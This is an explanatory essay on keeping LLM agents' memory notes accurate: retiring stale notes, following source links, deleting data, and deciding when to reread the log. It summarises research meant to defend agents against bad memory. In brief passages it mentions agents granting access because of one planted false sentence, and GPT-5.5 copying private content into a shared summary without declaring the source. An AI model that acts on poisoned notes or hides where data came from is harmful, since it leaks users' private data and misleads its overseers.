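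Retrieving more text did not help. When the researchers raised the retrieval limit from 64 to 512 tokens, the smaller model's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the retrieved text always included the newest statement.

Stronger models also do better without the old statement. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that shows the model only the latest of several conflicting statements. On 800 questions from the same collection, GPT-5.4's F1 score was 47.8 out of 100 with this system and 32.8 with ordinary search over the same number of statements. The scores are low partly because many questions require combining several facts.

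Search can't separate an old statement from its replacement by relevance, because both concern the same person or company. In *StaleBench* (2026), a test with real facts that had changed over time, search ranked the old version first 53% of the time, close to chance. Sorting by date puts the new version first but leaves the old one in the results. Two of the tested set-ups returned the same top statement for all 468 questions and differed only in the statements below it, yet the accuracy of the model that read them differed by 65.6 points. That model saw no dates, so it had little basis for choosing between old and new statements.

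### When memory is worse than no memory

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, ran a simulated agent through 160 tasks, 50 times over. The agent remembered which tool had worked for each kind of task, and partway through, the researchers changed which tool worked without telling it. These are the success rates after the full reversal:

| What the memory did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kept every entry active (append-only) | 0.210 |
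| Overwrote an entry after a new success | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Erased everything after a failure | 0.796 |
| Retired the contradicted entry (TEPA) | 0.950 |

Overwriting did not help because it required a success, and the agent rarely succeeded while it followed the old entry. Similarly, an agent that stops using the print shop cannot have a success there, so its old note is never overwritten.

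TEPA counts the observations that support an entry, $s$, and those that contradict it, $f$, and estimates how likely the entry is to be valid:

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA retires the entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 with at least three outcomes. The retired entry stays in an archive. Four deliveries on time and one late would give $q = 5/7 \approx 0.71$, so TEPA would keep "delivers on time" after order 5. That is reasonable for a tendency, but a single late delivery refutes a note containing "always".

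A fixed program chose the actions in this test, so the figures show what happens when an agent obeys its memory, not how often a language model would obey it. A version with real files also gave 0.950, but it used the same schedule and rule, so it adds little evidence. In a third test, a user's preferences reversed. After the reversal, a version of TEPA that tried out new entries before trusting them scored 0.872, compared with 0.138 for append-only memory and 0.837 for no memory. Over the whole test, it did no better than having no memory. Retiring old entries prevented the damage they would have caused, but the remaining memory was of little use in this test.

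### Four ways to decide that a note is out of date

**Age.** The simplest rule is to distrust notes after a fixed time. Zhou and colleagues also compared rules on numbered statements like those about *Figaro*, using a language model to answer. Keeping every statement active scored 58.3%, a window of recent statements 58.0%, and ranking by recency 51.0%. Replacing a fact's old value whenever a new one arrived scored 89.0%, and TEPA's more elaborate rule did no better. An age limit discards old facts that are still true and keeps recent ones that are already false. But only an age limit can catch a change that nobody reports, such as the lapsed administrator role in Kwon's tests.

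**New log entries.** Code can mark a note as doubtful when the log gains an entry on the same subject that is newer than the last one the agent had read when it wrote the note. This check takes almost no computation, but it marks many notes that are still accurate. For example, most emails from a print shop have no bearing on a note about its punctuality. The check also misses changes that the log records under another subject.

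**Contradiction.** A model can compare each new entry with the existing notes, but new entries rarely contradict a note outright. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycles to work later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The researchers hid both remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation and asked three questions. The first asked directly whether the old fact still held. The second took the old fact for granted, such as by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request that depended on the current facts, such as planning the week's commute.

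| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. When asked, Gemini usually answered correctly that the fact had changed, but it still complied with most requests that assumed it hadn't.

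Memory systems also failed to mark the old notes. When the new remark arrived, a system called LightMem retrieved the old note among its top three results in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

When CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, stores a new remark, it searches for notes on the same topic and on other topics the remark might affect. A model then decides whether to keep each note, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value unknown. The answering model can then rely only on active notes. CUPMem helped most with requests that assumed an outdated fact. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem still did worse than Gemini without it.

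Some of the scenarios reward a stronger conclusion than a careful agent should draw. In one, a user finds a scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the agent is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. The user might be on holiday, so "doubtful" would be a better status than "superseded". Similarly, a note about cycling that became outdated when the user broke a leg may become true again once the leg heals.

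A newer statement isn't always an update. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated four years of conversations for 12 users and tested six memory systems on three kinds of conflict. In a *dynamic* conflict, a fact changes, such as the user's job. In a *static* conflict, a later remark wrongly contradicts a fact that can't change, such as a birthplace. In a *conditional* conflict, both statements are true in different circumstances, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

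| Correct answers | Dynamic | Static | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% |
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% |

LangMem was best at real changes and among the worst at the other two kinds, which is what one would expect from a system that lets the newest statement win. It also retrieved the right memory for 78% of the questions about real changes but answered only 50% correctly. (One of the researchers works for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS.)

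In the static conflicts, the later statement is always the false one, so a system could score full marks by always trusting the earlier one. But a real user might mention the wrong birthplace in January and correct it in June. When two entries disagree about something that can't change, the agent should mark the note doubtful and ask the user.

No single rule suits every note, so the type of fact should determine which of the others applies.

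| Type of note | Example | When it stops being active |
|---|---|---|
| Past event | "Order 6 arrived on time" | Only if a correction arrives |
| Count | "Six of seven deliveries arrived on time" | At the next delivery |
| Current state | "The shop may deliver slowly in May" | At the end of its stated period, or after a set time if it has none |
| Instruction | "Get my approval before you send any order" | When the person who gave it withdraws it |
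| Judgement | "A poor choice for urgent jobs" | When any entry or note it rests on changes |

### Keeping old notes out of view

An agent should keep its old notes in storage for audits and questions about the past. It should leave them out of what the model normally reads, because they make answers about the present worse.

| Status | Question about the present | Question about the past |
|---|---|---|
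| Active | Show it | Show it |
| Doubtful | Show that the matter is unsettled, without the old value | Show it with its period |
| Superseded | Withhold it | Show it with its period |
| Withdrawn | Withhold it | Show it only to explain an old decision |

Labeling a stale note is weaker than hiding it from the model, because a model can't be misled by a note it never sees. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that ordinary search systems lost up to 14 points of accuracy when the researchers removed markers such as "outdated" from old facts, so models do make some use of them. But the "unverified" label in Kwon's tests did not help two models. The 2026 paper also describes a design in which code drops superseded facts before the model reads anything.

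The rule applies only to notes that describe the present. The record of order 5 doesn't become obsolete when order 6 arrives, because both are evidence about the supplier. If the agent withheld records of old deliveries, it would judge every supplier by its latest delivery.

### Finding everything that rests on a failed note

When a log entry turns out to be wrong, the agent also has to find the notes that depend on it. Jon Doyle described a general method in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). The system stores each belief with its justifications, the sets of other beliefs that support it. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. In symbols:

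$$\text{in}(n) \iff \exists J:\ \big(\text{every } m \in J^{+} \text{ is in}\big)\ \text{and}\ \big(\text{every } m \in J^{-} \text{ is out}\big)$$

Here $J^{+}$ contains the beliefs that a justification requires, and $J^{-}$ contains those that must be absent. When a belief goes out, the system relabels every belief that depended on it. A belief with a second, independent justification stays in. Beliefs can't justify each other in a circle, so every chain of support must end in something that needs no further justification, which for an agent would be a log entry.

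The absent beliefs matter for notes such as "always delivers on time", which rests partly on the log containing no late delivery. A source link can't point to an entry that doesn't exist, but the last entry seen shows how far into the log the writer had read without finding a late delivery.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this logic to notes in ordinary language, but keep the text of outdated notes for answering questions about the past. Their test gives only weak evidence that following the links improves answers. Errors rose from 3 to 11 in 300 questions without that step, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people had supplied all the links in advance.

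*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a simulation in which an agent publishes software and other items after checking that they pass verification, and remembers the verdicts to avoid repeating checks. A library passes only if the model it uses passes, and the model passes only if its signing key is valid. Many conversations later, a user mentions that the key has been revoked, without naming the library. The stored verdict on the library was true when the agent wrote it, but it contains no reference to the key.

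The researchers' system, Tether, stores each verdict with links to the exact items it depends on. Before the agent reads a verdict, code follows these links through the whole store. If any item along the chain has failed, the agent sees the verdict as "not established". The table covers items that failed because of something they depended on, except for the last column, which averages over all items.

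| What the memory did after a failure | Failing items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded the failure as one more fact | 62% | 0.27 |
| Withdrew the verdicts that depended on it (Tether) | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| Withdrew every earlier verdict | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Kept no verdicts, so the agent checked everything | 0% | 1.00 |

Withdrawing everything was as safe as following the links but needed 32% more checks. It is still a reasonable emergency measure for an agent that has no links.

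Tether withdraws a verdict without declaring it false, because the library might still pass if someone has signed the model with a new key. It also recomputes withdrawals on each read. When the researchers saved them in the store instead, the share of failing items published rose to 2.0%, because the model that wrote later records treated the saved values as user statements. For notes, this suggests that code should set the status and keep it out of the material a model writes from.

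The method depends on complete links. When users described the dependencies in one conversation and the agent checked the items in another, the share of failing items it published rose to between 9% and 22%. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when it was broken.

Models can't be relied on to declare their sources. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, tested agents that copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. Their system blocks such a summary if the agent declares where the content came from, but GPT-5.5 copied it without declaring the source. Every model failed every case of this kind. As a fallback, code can record which notes and entries were in the model's context when it wrote a note. That list should miss little, but it will include some items the note doesn't rest on, so some notes will be rebuilt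 unnecessarily.

### From withdrawal to rebuilding

MemTX also handles what depends on a failed belief according to its type. It revokes dependent beliefs and sets summaries aside until the agent can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It marks actions for reversal where possible and otherwise records that they can't be undone. Li and colleagues found rebuilding harder than withdrawal. In the longest chains, the system withdrew everything it should have, but the agent did not always replace the last belief within its budget.

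A crash in the middle of a repair could leave half the notes new and half old. MemTxn, a separate system despite its name, protects against this. Each update adds a new version of a note that points to the previous one, rather than overwriting it, and a table lists which version of each note is active. MemTxn saves a copy of that table before each update. If a fault leaves the store inconsistent, MemTxn restores the whole table from the copy and marks the displaced versions as rolled back.

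Cui and colleagues tested MemTxn on 68 conversation histories with four kinds of fault. In the hardest setting, it restored the correct state in all 272 runs. A simpler method that reverted only the note the agent had meant to change failed in all 136 runs with either of two kinds of fault, because those faults had also affected other records. Each test covered only one fault, and something outside MemTxn has to detect it.

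MemTxn restores an earlier state but doesn't follow source links to dependent notes. Restoring the table from before order 5 would remove a false note about that order, but also every correct update made since. An agent therefore needs both source links to find what a wrong entry has affected and a saved state to restore if the repair fails halfway.

### The late delivery that was on time

On 15 June, the receptionist writes to the purchasing agent: "I found the slip for order 5. It came on Wednesday 4 March. I only signed it in on Friday." The log stores this as entry 760. The leaflets had arrived on the due date, so entry 431 is wrong.

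The agent's notes about order 5 followed from the log, so no write-time check could have caught the error. The repair goes as follows.

1. Check the correction. The receptionist has the slip and no stake in the matter. If the print shop had sent the message, the agent should mark the notes doubtful and ask for the slip first.
2. Leave entry 431 as it is, and add an entry that cites 431 and 760 and gives the correct date.
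3. Follow the source links from entry 431 to every note that rests on it, directly or through another note.
4. Withdraw all of these notes together, so that the agent doesn't rebuild one from another that is still wrong.
5. Rebuild the notes from the log, starting with those that rest directly on log entries. Check each one before storing it, and link the old version to the new.
6. List the decisions the agent made while the old notes were active.

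| What the links lead to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery record | Six of seven deliveries arrived on time. Order 5 was two days late, after a warning. | All seven deliveries arrived on time. The shop warned that order 5 would be late, but it came on the due date. |
| Estimated chance that the next order arrives on time | 78% | (7 + 1) / (7 + 2) ≈ 89% |
| Judgement | A poor choice for urgent jobs | None, because the log no longer gives a reason for it |
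| Order 9 | Sent to another printer | The agent can't undo this, but records that it relied on a false delivery date |

The rumour about the shop's driver isn't based on entry 431, so its note stays unchanged. The shop's warning (entry 412) also stays in the log, since the shop did send it.

Editing the old text would be quicker than rebuilding it but riskier, and repeated rewriting also does damage. If the model deleted only the sentence about order 5, the record would still read "Six of seven deliveries arrived on time", and the judgement about urgent jobs, stored in a different note, would not change. Rebuilding still costs only about six cents.

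### Deletion requests

When someone has the right to have their data erased, the agent has to delete the content from the log and from every note that repeats it. This includes old versions that the agent no longer shows to the model, because withholding a note leaves its content in storage.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues from the software company Workday, measured what remains when a system deletes only the original text. The researchers planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in users' conversations and had a model summarize each conversation. They then deleted the codes in several ways and tried to get the agent to reveal them. The deletion test used 50 conversation histories, and the results here are for summaries of key facts.

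| What the system deleted | Codes recovered, Gemma 3 12B | Codes recovered, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| The code in the original text only | 21% | 22% |
| The code in the original text and in the summaries | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original text made no measurable difference. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned text, deleting the code from every copy, and replacing the code with a redaction marker all worked.

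About four in five codes were unrecoverable even without deletion, mostly because the summaries had left them out. A summary is more likely to keep a fact about someone's health than a random code, so the share that remains after deletion could be higher in real use. Chen and colleagues counted only exact copies, and acknowledge that this method can't detect a paraphrase. An agent could pass this test and still have a note that the user "has been seeing a specialist".

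Source links show which notes to rebuild after a deletion, as they do after a correction. Because some links will be missing, the agent should also search all its notes for the person's name and the deleted facts. Search indexes and backups need the same treatment. Restoring an old backup can bring deleted notes back, so the system should keep a list of deleted identifiers and delete anything on it again after every restoration.

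Deletion can also remove the evidence for a note that should stay. Suppose the colleague in marketing leaves the company and has their messages erased, including entry 640. The note "The print shop may deliver slowly in May because it may be losing its driver" doesn't name the colleague, but nobody can check it any more. The agent should try to rebuild such a note from the remaining records and withdraw it if none support it. A delivery count would survive, because the warehouse has its own records of the deliveries. A trust score based partly on the deleted messages would need recomputing, even though it contains none of their words.

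The log can keep a deleted entry's identifier, the date of deletion and the reason, provided that these don't identify the person. Anyone who later follows a source link to entry 640 will then see that someone deleted it on purpose, and won't mistake the gap for a fault in the log or an invented source.

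## Deciding when to reread the log

A user tells an agent about a severe peanut allergy, and the model that summarizes the conversation records only that they discussed "dietary preferences". Months later, the user asks whether a snack is safe. The note omits the allergy, which the agent needs to know to answer, even though the note is accurate, up to date, and would have passed a write-time check.

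Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, use this example to explain the *write-before-query* problem, in which a model has to choose what to put in a note before anyone knows which question the note will need to answer. Better writing reduces the problem but can't remove it. Like the print shop's score, the note also doesn't show what is missing, since "dietary preferences" would fit a user who merely dislikes olives.

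Zhu and colleagues had a system answer 1,540 questions from notes alone, and it got 378 wrong. In 41% of the errors, the notes it retrieved did not contain the answer, and in another 29% they were too general, such as "her home country" where the log had "Sweden". Reading the log for every question would avoid most of these errors, but in the same test it took 28 times as many input tokens. The agent therefore needs a way to decide when the notes are enough.

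### Notes first, with the log as a fallback

TierMem, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, works as follows:

1. Code divides the log into pages of about 1,000 tokens. The pages never change, and each has a permanent identifier.
2. When a page is full, a model writes notes on it, and code links each note to the page.
3. When a question arrives, the system searches only the notes. A small model called the *router* reads the question and the retrieved notes, and chooses either to answer or to escalate.
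4. If it escalates, the system reads the pages linked to those notes. If they don't settle the question, it searches the notes and the log for up to three rounds.
5. After an escalation, the system can store what it found as new notes, linked to the supporting pages.

To train the router, the researchers answered each practice question twice, once from the notes and once from the log. The router learned to reread the log when only the log gave the right answer. Training penalized wrong answers more heavily than unnecessary rereading.

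| | Notes only | Router | Log only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, correct answers | 75.5% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| LoCoMo, input tokens per question | 260 | 3,980 | 7,398 |
| LoCoMo, seconds per question | 1.2 | 6.8 | 17.2 |
| LongMemEval, correct answers | 67.8% | 75.2% | 80.8% |
| LongMemEval, input tokens per question | 380 | 4,895 | 7,298 |

On LoCoMo, routing closed about four fifths of the accuracy gap between using the notes and reading the log. Zhu and colleagues report that it used 54.1% fewer input tokens than reading the log every time, but that figure leaves out the router's own 584 input tokens per question. The table includes them, which makes the reduction 46%. The accuracy figures are probably all somewhat high, because the judge model was told to be generous and accept any answer that touched on the right topic.

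After training, the small router escalated 39.0% of the questions and caught 71.7% of those that needed escalation, up from only 44.7% before training. GPT-4.1-mini, with a prompt and no special training, caught 76.4% while escalating slightly fewer questions, and the overall accuracy was the same. An operator can therefore start with a prompt and a reasonably capable model.

Routing worked less well on LongMemEval, a test with longer histories, where it closed 57% of the accuracy gap between notes and the log. It did not narrow the gap on questions about facts that had changed. The system answered 75.6% of these questions correctly from notes, 74.4% with the router and 84.6% from the log.

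A likely reason is that the router checks only whether the notes contain an answer. One set of notes recorded that a woman had recommended a fantasy series to a friend but didn't give the title, so the router escalated when asked for it. The router's prompt tells it to answer if the notes directly state the answer, and outdated or false notes do. "Unreliable, often misses deadlines" fully answers whether the print shop is reliable, so a router of this kind would probably accept it.

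The evidence that source links improve answers is weaker than it first appears. TierMem answered 85.1% of the LoCoMo questions correctly with links and 83.6% when it had to search the log without them. Accuracy on questions escalated to the log was 81.7% with links and 77.5% without, but the two versions escalated partly different questions. On the questions both escalated, the version with links answered a net six more correctly. It had the same net gain on questions both answered from notes, where links played no part, so a difference of that size may be chance. Links are still essential for checking and repairing notes, whether or not they improve accuracy here.

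Zhu and colleagues switched off step 5 for these comparisons and tested it separately by asking the same 1,540 questions three times. The system answered 932 of them from notes in the first round and 1,224 in the third, with accuracy steady at about 85%. It had already looked up many of the answers in earlier rounds, so the test doesn't show that the added notes help with new questions. Zhu and colleagues call the additions verified, but their vetting prompt includes only the question and the proposed facts, so each addition should still go through a write-time check.

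### How much doubt should send an agent to the log

A router can estimate the probability that the evidence is sufficient, and the operator can set the threshold at which it stops. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Memory Suffices*, measured the effect of that threshold on AMA-Bench, a test of agents' long-term memory. Their quick method retrieves a few steps from the log itself, and their slow method has several models read longer stretches around those steps. The router stops after the quick method if its estimate reaches the threshold.

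| Threshold for stopping early | Questions stopped early | Score | Seconds spent on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 100% | 44.9% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 53.7% | 51.5% | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 30.0% | 55.2% | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 12.3% | 55.9% | 10.3 |
| Never stop | 0% | 56.5% | 11.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system lost 1.3 points and took 27% less time. With a threshold of 0.1, it lost another 3.7 points. An operator could vary the threshold by subject, using 0.5 for questions about stationery and skipping the router for questions about contracts.

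Such estimates have limits, however. In an example from *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how many days a remote shutter release took to arrive. The answer requires two entries, the order on 5 February and the arrival on 10 February. An ordinary search missed the arrival. It found the order and several other entries about photography, which were all relevant but together couldn't answer the question.

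Li and colleagues had people check the method's estimates of whether it had found enough information. Estimates made without knowing the right answer were too unreliable to decide when to stop searching, so their system uses a fixed budget, normally three rounds and six searches. It answered 82.2% of LongMemEval questions correctly, compared with 72.4% for the best competing system using the same store. Most of the improvement on LoCoMo came from the first extra search.

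These findings are compatible with the gains from routing. TierMem's router greatly reduced reading but missed 28% of the questions that needed the log. It's a reasonable way to save money on routine questions, but it misses too many to be a good safeguard for important ones. Once an agent has started to reread, a fixed budget is safer than stopping when the evidence seems sufficient.

Searching within a budget can also miss evidence. Li and colleagues found all the marked evidence for only 12 to 18% of the LoCoMo questions that combined several facts. If all the entries on a subject fit in the context window, the agent should read them all. Alternatively, the agent can run its own searches. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) describes an agent that searches raw chat logs by keyword and saves whole conversations that might be relevant. According to the paper's title, this approach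 rivals structured memory.

### Letting the agent reread while it works

TierMem decides whether to reread the log before it answers, but an agent in the middle of a task may discover that a note is wrong only when an action fails. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system built for this situation. After each practice run, a model writes an account of why the run succeeded or failed and extracts up to three lessons from it. Each lesson links to the account and the raw log, and the lessons are not merged or edited afterward.

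The lessons are often guesses, because the model is given only the result of the whole run and has to infer which of its actions caused it. One lesson that another memory method drew from several runs in a simulated house was that the task of looking at an object under a lamp ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. In one of those runs, however, a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several turns, and the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil. An agent that followed the lesson failed a task it could do without memory.

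WikiTrace shows the agent all the lessons at the start of a new task and gives it read-only access to the files they are based on. It prompts the agent to reread those files when a lesson doesn't explain exactly how to do something, comes from a failed run or contradicts another lesson, and whenever an action fails.

| | Average score on eight sets of tasks | Failures on tasks normally solved without memory |
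|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (rerun) |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons with linked evidence (WikiTrace) | 90.2 | 4.5% |

For the last column, Lee and colleagues ran each task three times without memory and counted it as solved if at least two runs succeeded. Because the agent's results vary from run to run, it would sometimes fail these tasks later anyway. To measure how often, the researchers ran every task three more times without memory. The agent failed 9.7% of the new runs on solved tasks, and this rate is the *rerun baseline*. With lessons alone, the rate was 6.5%, below the baseline, so the lessons prevented more failures than they caused. Adding linked evidence lowered it to 4.5%.

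Some lessons still did harm. A judge model examined 355 failures, across five memory methods, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. It traced 52% of the failures to a lesson or other memory item that the agent had followed, most often because the item was wrong. Wrong or misapplied lessons accounted for 26 failures with lessons alone and 13 with WikiTrace.

WikiTrace beat lessons alone by an average of 3.2 points, and this lead is more convincing than its size suggests because WikiTrace had the best score on all eight sets of tasks. With a second model, GLM-5.3-flash, the lead on three sets was 1.8 points. The extra reading raised the cost per task by only 17% over lessons alone.

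It is harder to say how much of the lead comes from the rereading itself. In the three simulated worlds, Lee and colleagues compared runs in which the WikiTrace agent opened the sources with the lessons-only agent's runs on the same tasks. WikiTrace led by 10.4 points when its agent opened the sources after a problem, such as a blocked action or a doubt about a lesson, and by 3.7 points when it opened them without one. The largest lead, 17.3 points, came when an action was blocked and the agent looked for one specific fact.

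The agent chose when to reread, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of rereading. It reread in 44% of runs on the hardest tasks and 22% on the easiest, and hard tasks leave more room for improvement. WikiTrace also beat lessons alone by 0.6 to 12.4 points, depending on the tasks, in runs where the agent opened no sources, which rereading can't explain. The prompt may explain this gain, since it warned the WikiTrace agent that the explanations of failed runs were often wrong, and the agent reported using 19 to 28% fewer lessons when it opened no sources. To separate the effect of rereading from that of the prompt, code could randomly allow or refuse each request to open the sources.

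### Agents that ignore their notes

Notes can mislead an agent only if it acts on them, and agents often don't seem to. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They tampered with agents' memories and checked whether the agents' results changed. They emptied raw records of past runs, shuffled their steps, or substituted records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied condensed notes, garbled them, or replaced them with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols.

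The raw records affected performance far more than the notes did. On simulated household chores, a large Qwen model succeeded in 78.4% of tasks with its normal memory. That fell to 47.8% when the researchers replaced one set of raw examples with unrelated ones, but only to 77.6% when they replaced the notes with symbols. GPT-5.2 fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when they shuffled the steps of its own past runs. On 100 general-knowledge questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with normal notes and 47 to 56% with altered ones, and these differences may be due to chance.

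Agents ignored the content of their condensed notes even in a system that stored nothing else. Success fell when Zhao and colleagues removed the notes, but changed little when they replaced the notes with irrelevant text or symbols. The agents apparently benefited from having a block of text there, whatever it contained.

Zhao and colleagues suggest three causes. The notes are often too vague to guide an action, models give most weight to the events of the current task, and some tasks need no memory because the model's existing knowledge is enough. Even tampering with the raw records made little difference on knowledge questions.

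Bad notes can still do harm. The altered notes in this study were obvious junk, such as sentences interrupted by "[CORRUPTED_561]" or the remark that "Literature contains various genres and styles." A model can disregard these much more easily than a specific, plausible falsehood. In Kwon's tests, agents granted access because of a single false sentence, and in Nakayashiki's, they sometimes chose the worse tool because of one misleading lesson.

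The same study also has cases where notes misled an agent that succeeded without them. In one, a user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. The agent had a note with advice not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, so it took a total from the list and reported $2,126.32. Without the notes, it opened the cancelled order and gave the correct figure, $365.42.

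An agent may therefore ignore a true but vague note and follow a false but precise one. Showing it the relevant log entries when it decides helps with both problems. But agents depend so heavily on raw records that the wrong ones can do a lot of damage. Some of the 30-point drop with unrelated examples must come from losing the useful ones, but the result is still a reason not to fill the context with loosely related history. An agent should find entries through source links or the party's name, and use a general search only if these fail.

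### The cost of rereading too much

TierMem escalated 601 of the 1,540 LoCoMo questions. For each of these, Zhu and colleagues also recorded what would have happened if TierMem had answered from the notes alone.

| | Right from the log | Wrong from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the notes | 313 | 26 |
| Wrong from the notes | 170 | 92 |

The notes would have been enough for 339 of these questions, or 56%. Rereading corrected 170 wrong answers and made 26 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 144. Each reread added about 8,000 input tokens, or 33,500 for each additional correct answer, which costs 27 cents at the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

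The router also failed to escalate some questions that it should have. In one of the paper's analyses, there were 61 of these missed escalations, compared with 371 needless ones. In two other analyses, based on different sets of wrong answers, there were 96 and 148 missed escalations.

An agent should reread when the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

$$L\,\big[\,p\,r - (1-p)\,h\,\big] > c$$

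Here $L$ is the loss from a wrong decision, $p$ is the chance that the note would lead to one, and $c$ is the cost of rereading. Rereading corrects a wrong decision with probability $r$ and makes a right one wrong with probability $h$. The table gives $r = 170/262 \approx 65\%$ and $h = 26/339 \approx 8\%$. At these rates, rereading does more harm than good when $p$ is below about 11%, even if $c = 0$.

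The 11% is only a rough guide. The rates come from questions the router had already flagged as doubtful, and some of the 26 spoiled answers may reflect ordinary variation between runs. The rates also come from searches of long histories, which can miss the decisive page or return outdated entries. An agent that reads every entry about one small supplier should spoil fewer good decisions.

Suppose a note has a 20% chance of leading to a wrong decision. Reading the print shop's eight orders costs six cents, so with the same rates, rereading is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than about 90 cents. For a supplier with a thousand orders, rereading costs about $8 and is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $117. Money is therefore a poor reason to avoid rereading a short file, but it matters for a long one, as does time if a customer is waiting.

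### A rule for rereading

An agent can rarely estimate these probabilities for a single note, but it can ask five yes-or-no questions. It should reread the log if the answer to any of them is yes.

| Test | Reread if | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A mistake would cost more than a limit the operator has set | Code |
| Reversibility | The agent can't undo the action, or the action would stop new evidence from arriving | Code, from a list of such actions |
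| Conflict | Two notes disagree, or an event contradicts a note | A model |
| Age | The note's period has ended, or the log has newer entries on the subject | Code |
| Missing detail | The decision needs a fact that the note doesn't contain | A model |

A router or an attentive agent can notice conflict, age and missing detail in a note. The rule also includes stakes and reversibility, which don't depend on how good the note looks, because a note can look complete and still omit a peanut allergy. For the same reason, a model's confidence in a note should never override these two criteria.

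How much the agent should read depends on which test triggered the rereading. If a detail is missing, the agent should start with the linked entries and then search up to a fixed limit. If a note is old, it should read the entries added since the model wrote that note. If two notes conflict, it should read the entries behind both. If a decision has serious consequences or can't be reversed, it should read everything about the subject and consult a source outside the log, because the log can be wrong too. The agent should form its new judgement before it sees the old note again.

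None of the five tests will catch a false note that is stated confidently if the decision based on it is minor and reversible. The agent should therefore also reread the log for a small random share of routine decisions, perhaps one in twenty. If the operator records what the agent would have done without rereading, these cases will also show how often its notes mislead it. Because the cases are random, the agent's own choices about when to reread won't bias the result.

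### A routine order and a final one

Suppose it is early June, before the receptionist finds the slip for order 5. The purchasing agent has to buy $60 of leaflets to restock a cupboard. Its note on the print shop is the delivery record of 12 May, which shows six of seven deliveries on time.

A late delivery would do little harm, and the agent could cancel the order or use another printer next time. No other active note disagrees with the record. Code finds no entries about the shop after entry 640, the last one the model had read. The note covers everything this decision needs, so the agent can rely on it and places the order after the office manager approves. If the job were a bound brochure, the note would not cover binding, because the shop has only ever delivered leaflets and posters. The agent would search the log for mentions of binding, find none, and ask the shop.

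Suppose the agent kept its first note, "unreliable, often misses deadlines", instead of replacing it with a score of −3, and is now considering removing the shop from the company's list of suppliers. Under the reversibility test, the agent should reread the log first, because the shop may not offer the same terms again, and once the orders stop, no new deliveries can show that the note is wrong. A router that checks only for a direct answer would stop at the note, since it seems to provide one.

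The agent reads all eight orders and finds support for neither "often" nor the score. Because the decision is hard to undo, it also asks reception for the delivery slip for order 5, the only one logged as late. The slip shows that the order arrived on time, so the agent has no reason left to drop the shop.

If the log had shown that five of seven deliveries were late, and the slips had confirmed it, the agent would have had grounds to raise the matter with the office manager, attaching the entries and the shop's own account. It could still have proposed keeping the shop for jobs without a deadline, which would have limited the harm from further delays and let the agent see whether the shop improved.
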